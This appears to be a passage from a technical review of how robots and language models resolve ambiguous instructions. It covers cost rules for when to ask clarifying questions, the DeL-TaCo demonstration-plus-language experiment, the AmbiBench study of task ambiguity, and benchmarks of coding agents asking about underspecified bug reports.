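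AIDE involves a person only after it detects a failure. It detected 57% to 64% of the fast part's failures. When the slow part failed, a person's help led to a correct result in 41% to 42% of cases.

### What a question costs

Whether a robot should ask depends on how likely it is to guess wrong, how bad that would be, and how much the question would bother the user. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, puts numbers on these. A needless question costs 1 point, and acting on an ambiguous instruction costs 5. Asking about an ambiguous instruction costs nothing. If p is the probability that the instruction is clear, and the only alternative is that it is ambiguous, the expected costs are:

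acting: 5 × (1 − p)
asking: 1 × p

The robot should act if p is greater than 5/6, or about 83%. If the penalty for a needless question doubles, that threshold falls to 5/7, or about 71%. For an instruction that might be unsafe, Derner sets the penalty for acting at 20 and the penalty for asking at 2, and the robot should act only if it is about 95% sure that the instruction is fine.

These penalties also give an estimate of how much AmbResVLM's detector helps. The table uses the detector's estimated error rates on real-world images and assumes that every question about an ambiguous instruction gets a useful answer.

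| Strategy | Cost per instruction if half are ambiguous | Cost per instruction if one in ten is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Never ask | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| Ask when AmbResVLM detects ambiguity | 0.97 | 0.87 |

In both cases a fixed rule does better than the detector. Different penalties would change the numbers, but a detector that flags clear instructions as often as ambiguous ones can't beat the better of the two fixed rules.

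Derner's system, CATWAY, estimates the probabilities by asking a language model ten times whether an instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, and once to rate its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. It then acts, asks or refuses, whichever has the lowest expected cost. Derner tested it on written household instructions with three small models from 2026, each with and without a reasoning step. CATWAY's average cost was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.83 when the model chose directly and 0.57 when the prompt also stated the costs.

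CATWAY had a lower cost but asked more questions. It asked questions about 29% of the instructions and carried out 72% of the clear ones, while the models that chose directly asked about 23% and carried out 92%. CATWAY had also learned from 432 labelled household instructions that the prompted models had not seen. On instructions for other kinds of robot, its advantage over the prompt that included the costs was statistically significant for only two of the six model setups.

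Asking a person is less useful when the answer may be wrong. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a robot that has dropped an object and needs to know the cause, such as a weak grip or a heavy object. It assumes that a person's answer is right 80% of the time, uninformative 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability a, the expected loss is 11 − 10a if it acts on that diagnosis and 6 − 1.5a if it asks first. The robot should therefore ask if a is below about 59% and act if it is higher. At 40%, for example, the expected loss is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, while at 80% it is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking.

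How a robot words a clarifying question affects how good the answer is. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) describes a method for choosing questions that are both informative and easy to answer, because a hard question can lead to a wrong or uncertain answer, and then to more questions.

The robot must also decide when to ask. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the robot applies a penalty for interrupting that is high just after it has asked something and then gradually falls. It asks when its entropy over the possible goals exceeds this penalty multiplied by log n, where n is the number of goals. With four equally likely goals, the entropy is log 4, so the robot asks as soon as the penalty is below 1. If one goal has a probability of 90%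 and the other three share the rest equally, it waits until the penalty is below about 0.31.

This rule ignores how bad a wrong guess would be. A robot choosing between two vials can have the same entropy as one choosing between two cups, even if one of the vials contains a lethal anaesthetic. Entropy is useful for choosing a question, but deciding whether to ask also requires something like Derner's costs. Even a perfect answer doesn't help if the robot goes for the usual object in a scene whatever the person says, as the policies in *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) mostly did.

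## A demonstration and an instruction together: the DeL-TaCo experiment

The learners in Sumers and colleagues' games got either demonstrations or words, but a robot can receive both at once. Several early systems could process both but were designed to take only one per task. Some were trained to represent demonstrations and language so similarly that giving both would have added little.

### One policy that accepts pictures or words

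In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, Lynch and Sermanet (2020) wanted to train a robot to follow written instructions without labeling every recording. People operated a simulated arm with no assigned tasks, and the researchers cut the recordings into windows of a second or two. The last frame of each window was its goal image. For less than 1% of the data, annotators also watched the window and wrote the instruction they would have given to get from the first frame to the last.

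Multicontext imitation learning (MCIL) gives each channel its own encoder but trains one policy for all of them. At each training step, it takes a batch of recordings for each channel, computes the behavioural cloning loss for each batch and averages the losses. The loss does not require a sentence and a goal image for the same task to have similar embeddings, though sharing a policy encourages this indirectly.

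The policy succeeded 68.6% of the time on 18 tasks when given sentences. A policy trained only on goal images succeeded 66.4% of the time when given goal images, and one trained only on 100 labelled demonstrations of each task succeeded 20.0% of the time when given sentences. The robot could therefore learn most of its movements from unlabelled recordings and still follow instructions in words.

BC-Z, the system of Jang and colleagues, links the channels directly. Its training penalises the distance between the embedding of a video and the embedding of the matching sentence:

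distance = 1 − cos(z_video, z_sentence)

The sentence encoder is fixed, so the penalty changes only the video embeddings. Without the penalty, these embeddings tended to reflect the starting arrangement of the objects instead of the task. Even with it, the robot succeeded on tasks absent from training only 4% of the time when given a few videos of people, compared with 32% when given a sentence.

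Myers, He and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Representations for Instruction Following*, matched sentences with goal images on a real robot. Their system, GRIF, learned from 7,000 recordings with sentences and 47,000 without. An instruction like "move the metal pan to the left" describes a change, so the goal encoder received the first image of the recording as well as the last. GRIF's contrastive loss made a sentence's embedding more similar to that of its own image pair and less similar to those of pairs from other recordings.

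He and Myers (2023), in *Goal representations for instruction following*, a plain-language account of the work, report that when these other recordings were chosen at random, the encoders often matched sentences to scenes and ignored the task. For example, an encoder can easily match an instruction about a mushroom to the only picture that contains one. The researchers therefore took up to half of the wrong examples from the same scene, so the encoders had to tell the tasks apart.

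On 15 instructions, GRIF succeeded 81% of the time on average. A version with BC-Z's loss reached 45% and a version of Lynch and Sermanet's method 30%, while a policy trained only on the labelled recordings always failed. Matching was only part of the reason, because GRIF also started from CLIP, the network trained on images and captions, and the other versions did not. On eight of the instructions, removing any one of the matching loss, the starting image or CLIP reduced GRIF's success from 74% to 41% or less.

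*MUTEX* matches all six of the channels it accepts. In the first stage of training, the network has to fill in hidden parts of one channel with the help of others. In the second stage, the training pulls the other five embeddings towards the video embedding, which stays fixed because video carries the most detail. This second stage raised success with text instructions from 39.4% to 53.0%. But giving the trained policy two channels at once did not help:

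| Channels | First alone | Second alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text goal and speech goal | 50.1% | 40.9% | 50.1% |
| Text goal and goal image | 50.1% | 61.6% | 59.2% |
| Speech instructions and video | 46.0% | 63.2% | 59.6% |

With all six channels, the policy succeeded 60.1% of the time, less often than with video alone. The paper's hypothesis is that the policy had already learned all the information the channels could add to one another. The tests also left little for a second channel to add, since a second description is redundant if the first already identifies the task. All the tasks came from the training set, and the researchers had removed text descriptions whose synonyms could refer to the wrong object.

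### What matching can erase

Training two channels' embeddings to match can remove information that only one channel carries. Suppose a robot pours water slowly in half its recordings and quickly in the rest. The goal image is the same full glass in both cases. Let one number in each sentence's embedding stand for speed, with 1 for "slowly" and −1 for "quickly". If the sentence embeddings are fixed, the image encoder gets closest to both on average by producing 0. If the sentence encoder can change too, both encoders can produce 0 and match perfectly, but then the word "slowly" has no effect on the robot.

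Myers and colleagues give "pour the water slowly" as an example of an instruction that doesn't suit GRIF. They otherwise consider it an advantage that GRIF removes information found only in the sentence or only in the image. GRIF learns mostly from goal images and then has to work from sentences alone, so a policy that relied on details visible only in images would fail when given a sentence.

For a robot that receives both channels, the same property is a drawback. Yu and Mooney object that BC-Z's loss makes the embedding of a demonstration nearly equivalent to that of its sentence, which defeats the purpose of giving the policy both. Their own system, DeL-TaCo, uses a contrastive loss. For a batch of tasks with demonstration embeddings d and sentence embeddings l, the loss for task i is

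−log [exp(dᵢ · lᵢ / τ) / Σ exp(dᵢ · lⱼ / τ)], summed over all tasks j in the batch

The constant τ, set to 0.1, controls how sharply the loss separates right from wrong pairs. The loss is small as long as each demonstration is clearly closer to its own sentence than to the others, even if it doesn't match that sentence exactly.

For example, let a sentence have the embedding (1, 0, 0) and its demonstration (0.8, 0, 0.6). The third number describes something that the sentence leaves out. The cosine between the two is 0.8, so BC-Z's loss is 0.2, and training will push the third number towards zero. If the batch has 15 other sentences, all with a cosine of 0 to this demonstration, the contrastive loss is

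−ln [e⁸ / (e⁸ + 15)] ≈ 0.005

Changing the demonstration's embedding further would gain almost nothing, so the third number can stay. Real sentences about similar tasks have more similar embeddings than the ones in this example, which makes the pressure stronger.

GRIF's loss is also contrastive, so a contrastive loss doesn't by itself preserve information unique to one channel. The researchers train GRIF's encoders only to match the two channels, then freeze them and train the policy, so nothing rewards the encoders for keeping a feature that the other channel lacks. DeL-TaCo's demonstration encoder is also trained on the policy's errors, which rewards it for keeping any detail that helps predict the robot's actions.

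### Three hundred tasks with overlapping descriptions

Yu and Mooney tested DeL-TaCo on a simulated robot arm. Each scene has three different objects and two containers, one red and one green, in randomly chosen quarters of the workspace. The robot has to put the specified object in the specified container. The instructions, such as "Put cup shaped object in right bin", follow a template.

An instruction can identify any of the 32 objects by its name, by one of eight colours or by one of ten shapes, which makes 50 object descriptions. It can identify the container as red, green, front, back, left or right. Pairing each object description with each of the six container descriptions gives 300 tasks.

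These descriptions overlap. If a demonstration shows a cup going into a red container at the front left, the person could mean the red container, the front one or the left one. They might also want this particular cup, any object of that colour or any object of that shape. One demonstration can therefore fit up to nine of the 300 tasks, but the instruction always fits exactly one.

In the main test, the robot trained on 198 tasks involving 24 of the objects, four of the colours and five of the shapes. The other 102 tasks used the remaining objects, colours and shapes. Training included all six words for the containers. For each new task, the robot got one demonstration and one sentence, then had to do the task with the objects and containers in different places.

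A script generated all the demonstrations. The paper's main text gives a total of about 40,000 to 50,000 for training, but an appendix gives 26,000 to 31,000. At 200 demonstrations for each of 198 tasks, the total would be 39,600.

### How the two channels reach the policy

DeL-TaCo turns each sentence into an embedding with MiniLM, a small pretrained language model whose weights stay fixed. A small image network, trained from scratch, encodes the demonstration. The policy uses a third network to process the robot's current camera image and takes in the two embeddings at different points.

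The demonstration's embedding enters through a technique called feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM, which Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, introduced for answering questions about pictures. An image network produces many feature maps, grids of numbers that record how strongly some pattern appears at each place in the image. FiLM rescales and shifts each map F:

F′ = γF + β

A small network calculates a separate γ and β for each map from the task embedding. Suppose one map responds to red and has the value 0.9 at a red cup and 0.2 at a grey vase. With γ = 2 and β = −1, these values become 0.8 and −0.6. Many networks then set negative values to zero, which leaves only the response to the cup. With γ = 0, this map's response to red has no effect.

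Joining the task embedding to a layer's input is weaker than FiLM because, as Perez and colleagues point out, it only adds a shift, with γ fixed at 1. The one-hot IDs described earlier work this way at the first layer. A shift changes the values at the cup and the vase by the same amount, so they still differ by 0.7 for every task. Later layers can make up for this, but FiLM lets the task directly change what the network extracts from the image. In the original experiment, a network with FiLM correctly answered 97.7% of questions about scenes of simple shapes, compared with 92.6% for people.

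DeL-TaCo joins the sentence embedding and the position of the arm to the policy only after the image processing. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The program picks 16 training tasks at random, with 64 samples for each.
2. The two encoders turn the demonstrations and sentences into embeddings.
3. The policy tries to predict the recorded actions from the camera images and both embeddings.
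4. The program adds the error in these actions to ten times the contrastive loss.
5. It adjusts the policy and the demonstration encoder to reduce this sum.

For a new task, the robot encodes the demonstration and the sentence once and uses the same embeddings throughout the attempt.

### What the second channel added

The table shows the success rates on new tasks. The second column is for an easier test, in which the robot had trained with all 32 objects and only the colours and shapes in the instructions were new.

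| Task input | New objects, colours and shapes | New colours and shapes only |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot ID | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| Sentence | 17.1% | 25.4% |
| Demonstration | 20.8% | 20.0% |
| Demonstration and sentence | 25.8% | 31.6% |
| One-hot ID, trained on the test tasks | 69.3% | 61.7% |

Among policies not trained on the test tasks, the one given both a demonstration and an instruction did best. One-hot IDs failed, as expected, because a new ID has no learned meaning. The last row, which Yu and Mooney call an oracle, shows how well the policy could do when trained on the test tasks.

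The success rates are low. A robot that chose an object and a container at random would succeed 16.7% of the time if its movements never failed, which is about the sentence-only policy's score. But movements did fail, since even the oracle succeeded only 69.3% of the time. If every policy moved as well as the oracle, random choice would succeed in about 11.6% of attempts. On the same assumption, the policy given both a demonstration and a sentence chose correctly about 37% of the time, the one given only a demonstration 30%, and the one given only a sentence 25%. These are rough estimates, because the oracle may sometimes have chosen wrongly and the other policies probably handled unfamiliar objects less well. A separate score for the choice, like Guo and colleagues' Intent Score, would have measured directly how often each policy chose correctly.

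How the researchers trained and connected the channels mattered more than whether there were two of them. Adding a sentence to the demonstration gained 5 points in the main test. Changing the loss or leaving out FiLM had a much larger effect, though the other two changes in this table had smaller ones:

| Version of DeL-TaCo with both channels | Success |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 25.8% |
| BC-Z's cosine loss instead of the contrastive loss | 12.5% |
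| No loss to relate the two embeddings | 10.0% |
| Both embeddings enter through FiLM | 22.4% |
| Both embeddings joined to the image embedding, without FiLM | 7.9% |
| DistilBERT instead of MiniLM as the sentence encoder | 27.1% |

The result with the cosine loss supports Yu and Mooney's choice but not their whole explanation for it. If that loss had only turned the demonstration's embedding into a copy of the sentence's, the policy should have done about as well as with the sentence alone, which gave 17.1% success. It did worse, so the loss must also have caused some other problem. Yu and Mooney's own versions of BC-Z and MCIL succeeded 6.7% and 7.5% of the time.

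The demonstration-only policy also relied on language during training, when its encoder learned from the sentences through the same contrastive loss. It went without them only in the test, so its 20.8% doesn't show what a robot could learn from demonstrations alone.

DistilBERT, another small language model, gave the best result of all with a demonstration but only 9.4% without one. This is likely because the demonstration showed which object to pick up, so the policy needed the sentence mainly to identify the container, and the container words were all familiar. The headline result is lower than DistilBERT's best because Yu and Mooney used MiniLM for the main experiments. They chose it because it did better on average across the sentence-only and two-channel tests and made training more stable.

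Larger pretrained image encoders did not help. When a frozen version of CLIP encoded both the sentences and the demonstrations, the success rate was 14.4% with a sentence alone, 3.5% with a demonstration alone and 15.8% with both. CLIP was trained mostly on photographs, and Yu and Mooney suspect that it couldn't distinguish the simulated demonstrations from one another.

### Ambiguity or grounding?

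Yu and Mooney conclude that the demonstration and the sentence disambiguate each other. In the main test, only the sentence could disambiguate the demonstration. The sentence identified one task out of 300, so by the definition used here the demonstration was redundant once the sentence was given. Yet adding the demonstration raised success from 17.1% to 25.8%. This gain must come from grounding, or from making the policy easier to train. For example, a robot that has never encountered the phrase "trapezoidal prism shaped object" can learn from the demonstration what one looks like.

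On the other hand, the sentence could resolve real ambiguity. Suppose a robot understands the demonstration perfectly but doesn't know whether the person means the red, front or left container. In a new layout, its best option is to choose the container that fits the most readings. This is right about three times in four, because the readings often agree by chance. Telling the robot which reading is correct could therefore raise its success rate by up to a third, from 20.8% to about 27.7%, and the actual rate was 25.8%. Ambiguity about the container could explain the whole gain, but only if the demonstration-only policy chose between containers about as well as the ambiguity allowed, which seems unlikely because it failed four times in five.

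In the easier test, adding the sentence to the demonstration raised the score by 11.6 points, compared with 5 in the harder test. Every instruction in the easier test referred to the object by colour or shape, which made the demonstrations more ambiguous. Someone who wanted "the blue object" moved might have demonstrated with a blue cup, while the robot's scene contained a blue table. Yu and Mooney attribute the larger gain to this ambiguity. But the score with sentences alone also rose, from 17.1% to 25.4%, which shows that the sentences were easier to understand in this test, and that could also explain the larger gain.

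Another test used a scene with two identical objects in different places and a third, different object. The instruction identified the container but not which of the two identical objects to move. The demonstration showed which one to move but was ambiguous about the container. A robot would therefore need both to identify the task, even if it understood each one perfectly.

Success was 18.4% with the sentence, 27.5% with the demonstration and 30.5% with both. The gain over the demonstration alone fell from 5 points to 3, which is about how much the results varied between training runs. Yu and Mooney explain that the sentence now gave less information than before. The scene also gave more, because a robot that learned to ignore the odd object out would guess correctly one time in four instead of one in six. The higher success rates in this test are therefore not evidence of better understanding.

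The experiment shows little about what demonstrations in general can add to language, because the demonstration encoder received only the first and last frames. These were essentially a picture of the starting scene and a goal image, like the pairs of images in GRIF. Yu and Mooney found that more frames didn't help, since picking up an object and putting it down is a short task with little to see in between. But if a person says "pour the water" and then demonstrates pouring it slowly, a robot that receives only images of the empty glass and the full one can't learn from the demonstration to pour slowly. The demonstrations also showed the same simulated robot doing the task, which avoids the difficulty that BC-Z had with videos of people.

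The scoring makes all the reported success rates somewhat too high. Yu and Mooney tested each policy 80 to 90 times during training, with two attempts at every test task and three separate training runs, and reported the average of the ten best rounds. If a policy's true success rate stayed at 20% throughout, choosing the best ten rounds would still add nearly 3 points by chance. The effect would be about the same for a policy at 26%, so it doesn't explain the gap between the two policies. But a user who trained the policy once and kept the final version should expect a lower success rate than the one reported.

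### Is one sentence worth fifty demonstrations?

Yu and Mooney measured how much effort an instruction saves by training the demonstration-only policy further on the test tasks and checking when it matched DeL-TaCo's 25.8%.

| Extra demonstrations per test task | Success with a demonstration only |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.8% |
| 10 | 23.4% |
| 25 | 24.6% |
| 50 | 26.1% |
| 100 | 32.9% |

Matching the benefit of one sentence per task took 50 extra demonstrations per task, or about 5,100 in total. The exact number is uncertain because the result with 25 demonstrations was only 1.2 points below DeL-TaCo's, and the standard deviations were 2.5 and 3.4 points. A safer estimate is that a sentence was worth tens of demonstrations.

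Most of these demonstrations can't have been necessary to resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the person means the left container. In each new demonstration, that container has about an even chance of being red and about an even chance of being at the front, so each demonstration has about an even chance of ruling out each wrong reading. After five extra demonstrations, an ideal observer would have ruled out both with a probability of (31/32)², or about 94%. The robot needed ten times as many. Much of the extra training probably went into recognising and grasping new objects, which a person would have to teach even if the task were unambiguous.

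The comparison also doesn't measure how much work people would save, because the demonstrations came from a program and the sentences from a template. Yu and Mooney collected five human paraphrases of each instruction through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, but left testing them to future work. Real users might leave out the detail that the demonstration also leaves open, or describe it in words unfamiliar to the policy. As *MUTEX* points out, a policy like this needs the new task specified in every channel. A user who doesn't want to demonstrate the task can't give the instruction alone.

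Later work has also combined demonstrations with language, including to learn reward functions. In *Learning Automata from Demonstrations, Examples, and Natural Language*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues use both to learn a deterministic finite automaton, a set of states and fixed rules for moving between them that can specify a task without ambiguity. They found that adding language significantly reduced the demonstration data their method needed. This agrees with Yu and Mooney's result, but it doesn't replicate the robot experiment because it uses a different kind of system.

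*Augmenting Robotic Capabilities through Natural Language* (Yu, 2025) restates the original claim that pairing a sentence with a single demonstration makes learning new tasks much more efficient. One of Yu's later projects uses language to help robots transfer what they learn in simulation to the real world with only a few real demonstrations. In another, either the robot or the person can start a conversation to ask for or offer help. That robot had 50% more successful trials than a baseline built on a language model, and over three quarters of the 18 participants preferred it. Conversation also avoids a limitation of DeL-TaCo, which receives its demonstration and sentence before it starts and can't get clarification if both leave something ambiguous.

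## Instructions and examples together in language models: AmbiBench

A prompt to a language model can combine an instruction with worked examples, much as Yu and Mooney's robot received a sentence with a demonstration. The model learns the task from the prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. It doesn't need separate encoders for the instruction and the examples because both are text.

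An instruction or an example alone can fit several tasks. Suppose someone asks a model to "write out these British dates in full" and gives one example, in which 5/5/2026 becomes "5 May 2026". The word "British" indicates that the day comes first, but the instruction leaves the output format open, since "May 5th, 2026" is also written out in full. The example shows the format but not whether the first number is the day or the month. Together, the instruction and example determine both how to read the dates and how to write them.

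### Two ways to sort every sentence

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, built a test called AmbiBench to measure how well people and models cope with such prompts. The task is to label short sentences X or Y according to some rule. Every sentence has two features that could explain its label. If "The dog is in the meadow" has the label X, for example, X could stand for animals or for outdoor locations. There are six features in three fixed pairs, and each feature is the basis of one task:

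| Example sentence | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| The duck is in the canyon | Human or animal | Indoors or outdoors |
| She is in the museum with the rabbi | Religious or secular leader | "He" or "she" |
| Paul Atreides may not be in the film studio | Proper or common noun | Negated or not |

A program fills in the sentences from lists of words, so the researchers could control which rules fitted each prompt. The sentences are clear, and only the rule for labelling them is in doubt.

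The instruction came in two versions. The informative version stated the rule, as in "Output 'X' if the sentence contains an animal and 'Y' otherwise". The uninformative version replaced the animal with the words "category withheld", so it gave only the format of the answer. The researchers made the examples ambiguous too by using two in which the features coincided, such as a human indoors and an animal outdoors. The model then had to label a sentence that broke this pattern.

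### One item worked by hand

The following item comes from AmbiBench. A learner that knows the rule depends on one of the two features starts with four possible rules, assumed here to be equally likely. Each row of the table adds one piece of information.

| What the learner finds out | Rules that still fit | Bits left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | X for humans; X for animals; X for indoors; X for outdoors | 2 |
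| "The horse is in the woodlands" is Y | X for humans; X for indoors | 1 |
| "The student is in the laboratory" is X | X for humans; X for indoors | 1 |
| The instruction: X if the sentence refers to a human | X for humans | 0 |

The learner must label the sentence "The mountain lion is in the film studio". The correct label is Y if X stands for humans, but X if X stands for indoors, so the learner can only guess without the informative instruction.

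The second example doesn't help distinguish the two rules because it reverses both features and the label together. A hundred more examples of humans indoors and animals outdoors would still fit both rules, just as extra CoinRun levels don't help if the coin is always at the end. But a single labelled example of an animal indoors would identify the intended rule as well as the instruction does.

The informative instruction identifies the rule by itself, so the examples are redundant for a model that understands it. The demonstrations in DeL-TaCo's main test were redundant in the same way. AmbiBench has no instructions that complement the examples. "Sort these by location" would be such an instruction, because it leaves two possible rules (X for indoors or X for outdoors), and one labelled sentence decides between them.

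Strictly speaking, many more than four rules fit the examples. "X if the sentence contains the letter b" also fits them, though few people would think of it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that real prompts can leave any number of tasks open, while theirs leave only two.

### What people and models scored

In the first experiment, each prompt had an instruction, two coinciding examples and a third sentence to label. Each model labelled 720 prompts for each version of the instruction, and 84 people labelled one prompt each.

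With the uninformative instruction, people and many of the models were right about half the time, as expected from guessing. Some models did worse because they answered with other letters, such as Z. When the rule involved negation, however, people always found it without being told. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation stands out to people but not to models.

With the informative instruction, people made no mistakes in five of the six tasks. Two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close, and all the other models did relatively poorly. The human scores are uncertain because only about five to nine people did each task with each version of the instruction.

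The second experiment tested what people and models could learn from examples. Given only the uninformative instruction, they labelled 20 sentences and saw the correct answer after each one. The two features now varied independently. After the first answer, two rules remain possible, and each further answer has an even chance of ruling one out. An ideal learner would therefore have an 87.5% chance of knowing the rule after four answers, and about a 98% chance after seven.

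The 96 people in this experiment and all the models did worse than a simulated ideal learner. The simulation was slightly too weak because it guessed at random until only one rule was left. When two rules remain, they give the same label for half of all sentences, so a learner using this overlap would be right 75% of the time before it knew the rule.

The best model, text-davinci-002, clearly outperformed the people, who did about as well as Jurassic-1 Jumbo (178 billion parameters) and OpenAI's curie (6.7 billion). Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling text-davinci-002's performance superhuman, because people may have become tired or distracted over 20 sentences.

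Neither size nor training on human feedback, which uses people's examples and ratings of good answers, explained the models' scores on its own. OpenAI's davinci, with 175 billion parameters, did worse than the smaller curie. The feedback-trained version of davinci did far better than the original, but the feedback-trained version of curie did worse than the original. The combination of size and feedback seems to have mattered, but OpenAI had not published the size or training data of the feedback-trained models, so they may have differed in other ways too.

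A model that applied the right rule could not always name it. After the 20 examples, the researchers asked text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 to name the withheld category. The models sometimes got it right, especially for religious leaders and proper nouns, but struggled with the other four tasks, so a user could not have relied on asking them how they had interpreted the examples.

### Training on ambiguous prompts

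Tamkin and colleagues suspected that the human feedback data contained vague instructions followed by examples that clarified them. To test whether such prompts could explain the improvement, they finetuned the original davinci on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks, then tested it on the other two. The finetuned model matched text-davinci-002 and appeared to do better over the first eight examples.

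They also finetuned a control version on prompts in which only one feature varied, such as prompts that included both humans and animals, but always indoors. This version did not improve. Unlike the ambiguous prompts, its training prompts never required it to work out which of two features mattered. After finetuning on the ambiguous prompts, davinci could also find rules based on features that were not in its finetuning data, so the skill it learned was general.

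Features of the examples can also coincide by accident. In a more practical test, the researchers asked text-davinci-002 to write commands that create storage space on Amazon's cloud service. The prompt included two examples, both for people with Japanese names and both putting the storage in Japan. The next request was for someone with a name such as Margaret Richards. The examples fit "always use Japan" and "choose a region to suit the name" equally well.

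The model sometimes followed one rule and sometimes the other. It chose a region outside Japan far more often for white American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one example with a name of the same origin as the new person's almost eliminated the problem. But a user might not realise the extra example was necessary, because the region is a small part of a long command.

### Vague requests to coding agents

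People now give similar prompts to coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. A bug report usually describes the problem in words and may add something concrete, such as an error message or an example of the wrong output, which gives the agent a second source of information about the task.

Kobalczyk and colleagues added examples of inputs and correct outputs to programming prompts. They point out that such examples may steer a model towards correct programs even when the description was already clear. Better performance therefore doesn't prove that the examples resolved an ambiguity. The same problem arose in interpreting the DeL-TaCo results.

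Requests for software often leave out a requirement. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) calls this underspecification and reserves "ambiguity" for requests with more than one reading. Under the broader definition used here, a missing requirement can also make a request ambiguous. The distinction is still useful because a missing requirement is harder to notice than a vague word.

One way to detect either problem is to have a model write several programs and check whether they behave differently. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) shows that this often fails. Programs written for vague versions of short Python exercises were on average 2.79 times as inconsistent as those written for the originals. But for 50.3% to 73.0% of the vague exercises, depending on the model and the set of exercises, ten programs in a row behaved identically because they all followed one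 reading, so comparing them did not reveal the others.

### Whether models guess or ask

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) describes at least three ways a model can respond to a vague request. The model can ask a question, state an assumption and proceed, or answer as if nothing were missing. Stating an assumption gives the user a chance to catch a mistake, but it may be too late if the agent has already deleted a file.

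Models may recognise an ambiguity without mentioning it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions, more than half of them ambiguous. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones but also flagged many clear ones. When given only the question, they typically answered directly more than 95% of the time. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

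*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on 500 real bug reports from Python projects. GPT-4o shortened each report, removing code snippets and error messages in particular. A simulated user had the full report and could answer questions. In one test, each agent received either the full or the shortened report, with a prompt that allowed or strongly encouraged questions. The table shows how often the agents asked questions.

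| Model | Allowed: full report | Allowed: shortened report | Encouraged: full report | Encouraged: shortened report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 56% | 3% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 19% | 36% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 3% | 6% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 30% | 69% | 4% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 43% | 93% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the prompt didn't mention questions, the models normally asked none. When encouraged to ask questions, Llama asked about almost everything and Qwen still asked none. Only Claude Sonnet 4 became better at telling the two kinds of report apart without also asking more needless questions.

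Asking questions helped every model. In a separate test, the prompt required the agents to ask about the shortened reports. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate was then 89% of its rate with full reports, and Llama's was 54%. An agent can also find some missing information itself, for instance by running the program and reproducing the error. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and asked about four questions per task. Qwen asked six and obtained about the same amount of information.

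Some gaps in a task's specification appear only after work has begun. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) starts with clear programming and database tasks and adds three to five problems to each, such as a missing value or two contradictory requirements. The agent can resolve these problems only by asking. The table shows how often it succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

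| Model | Database: full information | Database: had to ask | Software: full information | Software: had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The scores are low partly because an agent fails a task if it misses a single problem. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the problems. If it found each problem independently with that probability, it would find all four problems in a typical task in about 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts about 36% of the time. Its actual score of 39.3% is close to that 36%, which is consistent with an agent that notices most problems but rarely all of them.

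When Claude Opus 4.6 had the written task but no access to the database, it asked about just 11% of the problems. Many of the gaps could be seen only by looking at the data.

Scale Labs, which runs the benchmark's leaderboard, gives two newer models, Muse Wonder 1.0 and GPT-6 Astra, scores of 79.67 and 65.32. Both scores are higher than any the four earlier models got for task completion or question quality when they had to ask. Training can also improve how models ask questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a model with 32 billion parameters for asking relevant questions, and it completed more tasks, with gains that carried over between databases and software.

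### What the answers are worth

An agent that asks good questions must also understand the answers and write working software. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured these abilities separately in *SWE-Clar*, much as Guo and colleagues did with their Intent and Execution Scores for robots. They built 100 tasks from real freelance software jobs worth at least $4,000 each. The agent first questioned a simulated client. One copy of the agent then wrote the software without further help, while another answered questions about what the client wanted.

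GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% for its understanding of the requirements, and its software passed every test in 67 of the 100 tasks. The figures were 84.0% and 63 tasks for Claude Opus 5, and 84.3% and 60 tasks for Claude Fable 5.1. Across nine models, better understanding correlated with better software (0.89), but more capable models may be better at both. The agents' instructions told them to clarify important details, so these results don't show how often they would have asked unprompted.

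*Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that clarification improved both the written requirements and the resulting code on 341 tasks involving games, apps and websites. But models that asked questions more effectively did not always write better requirements. Some simulated users gave vague answers or changed their minds, so the models also had to combine what they learned over several rounds.

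*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) removes the goal or a technical condition from programming problems, or replaces a precise term with a vague one. In a single reply, GPT5-Coder's questions covered 87% of the points needed to establish the user's intent, but only 66% of the missing technical conditions. In conversation, it recovered 95% of those conditions.

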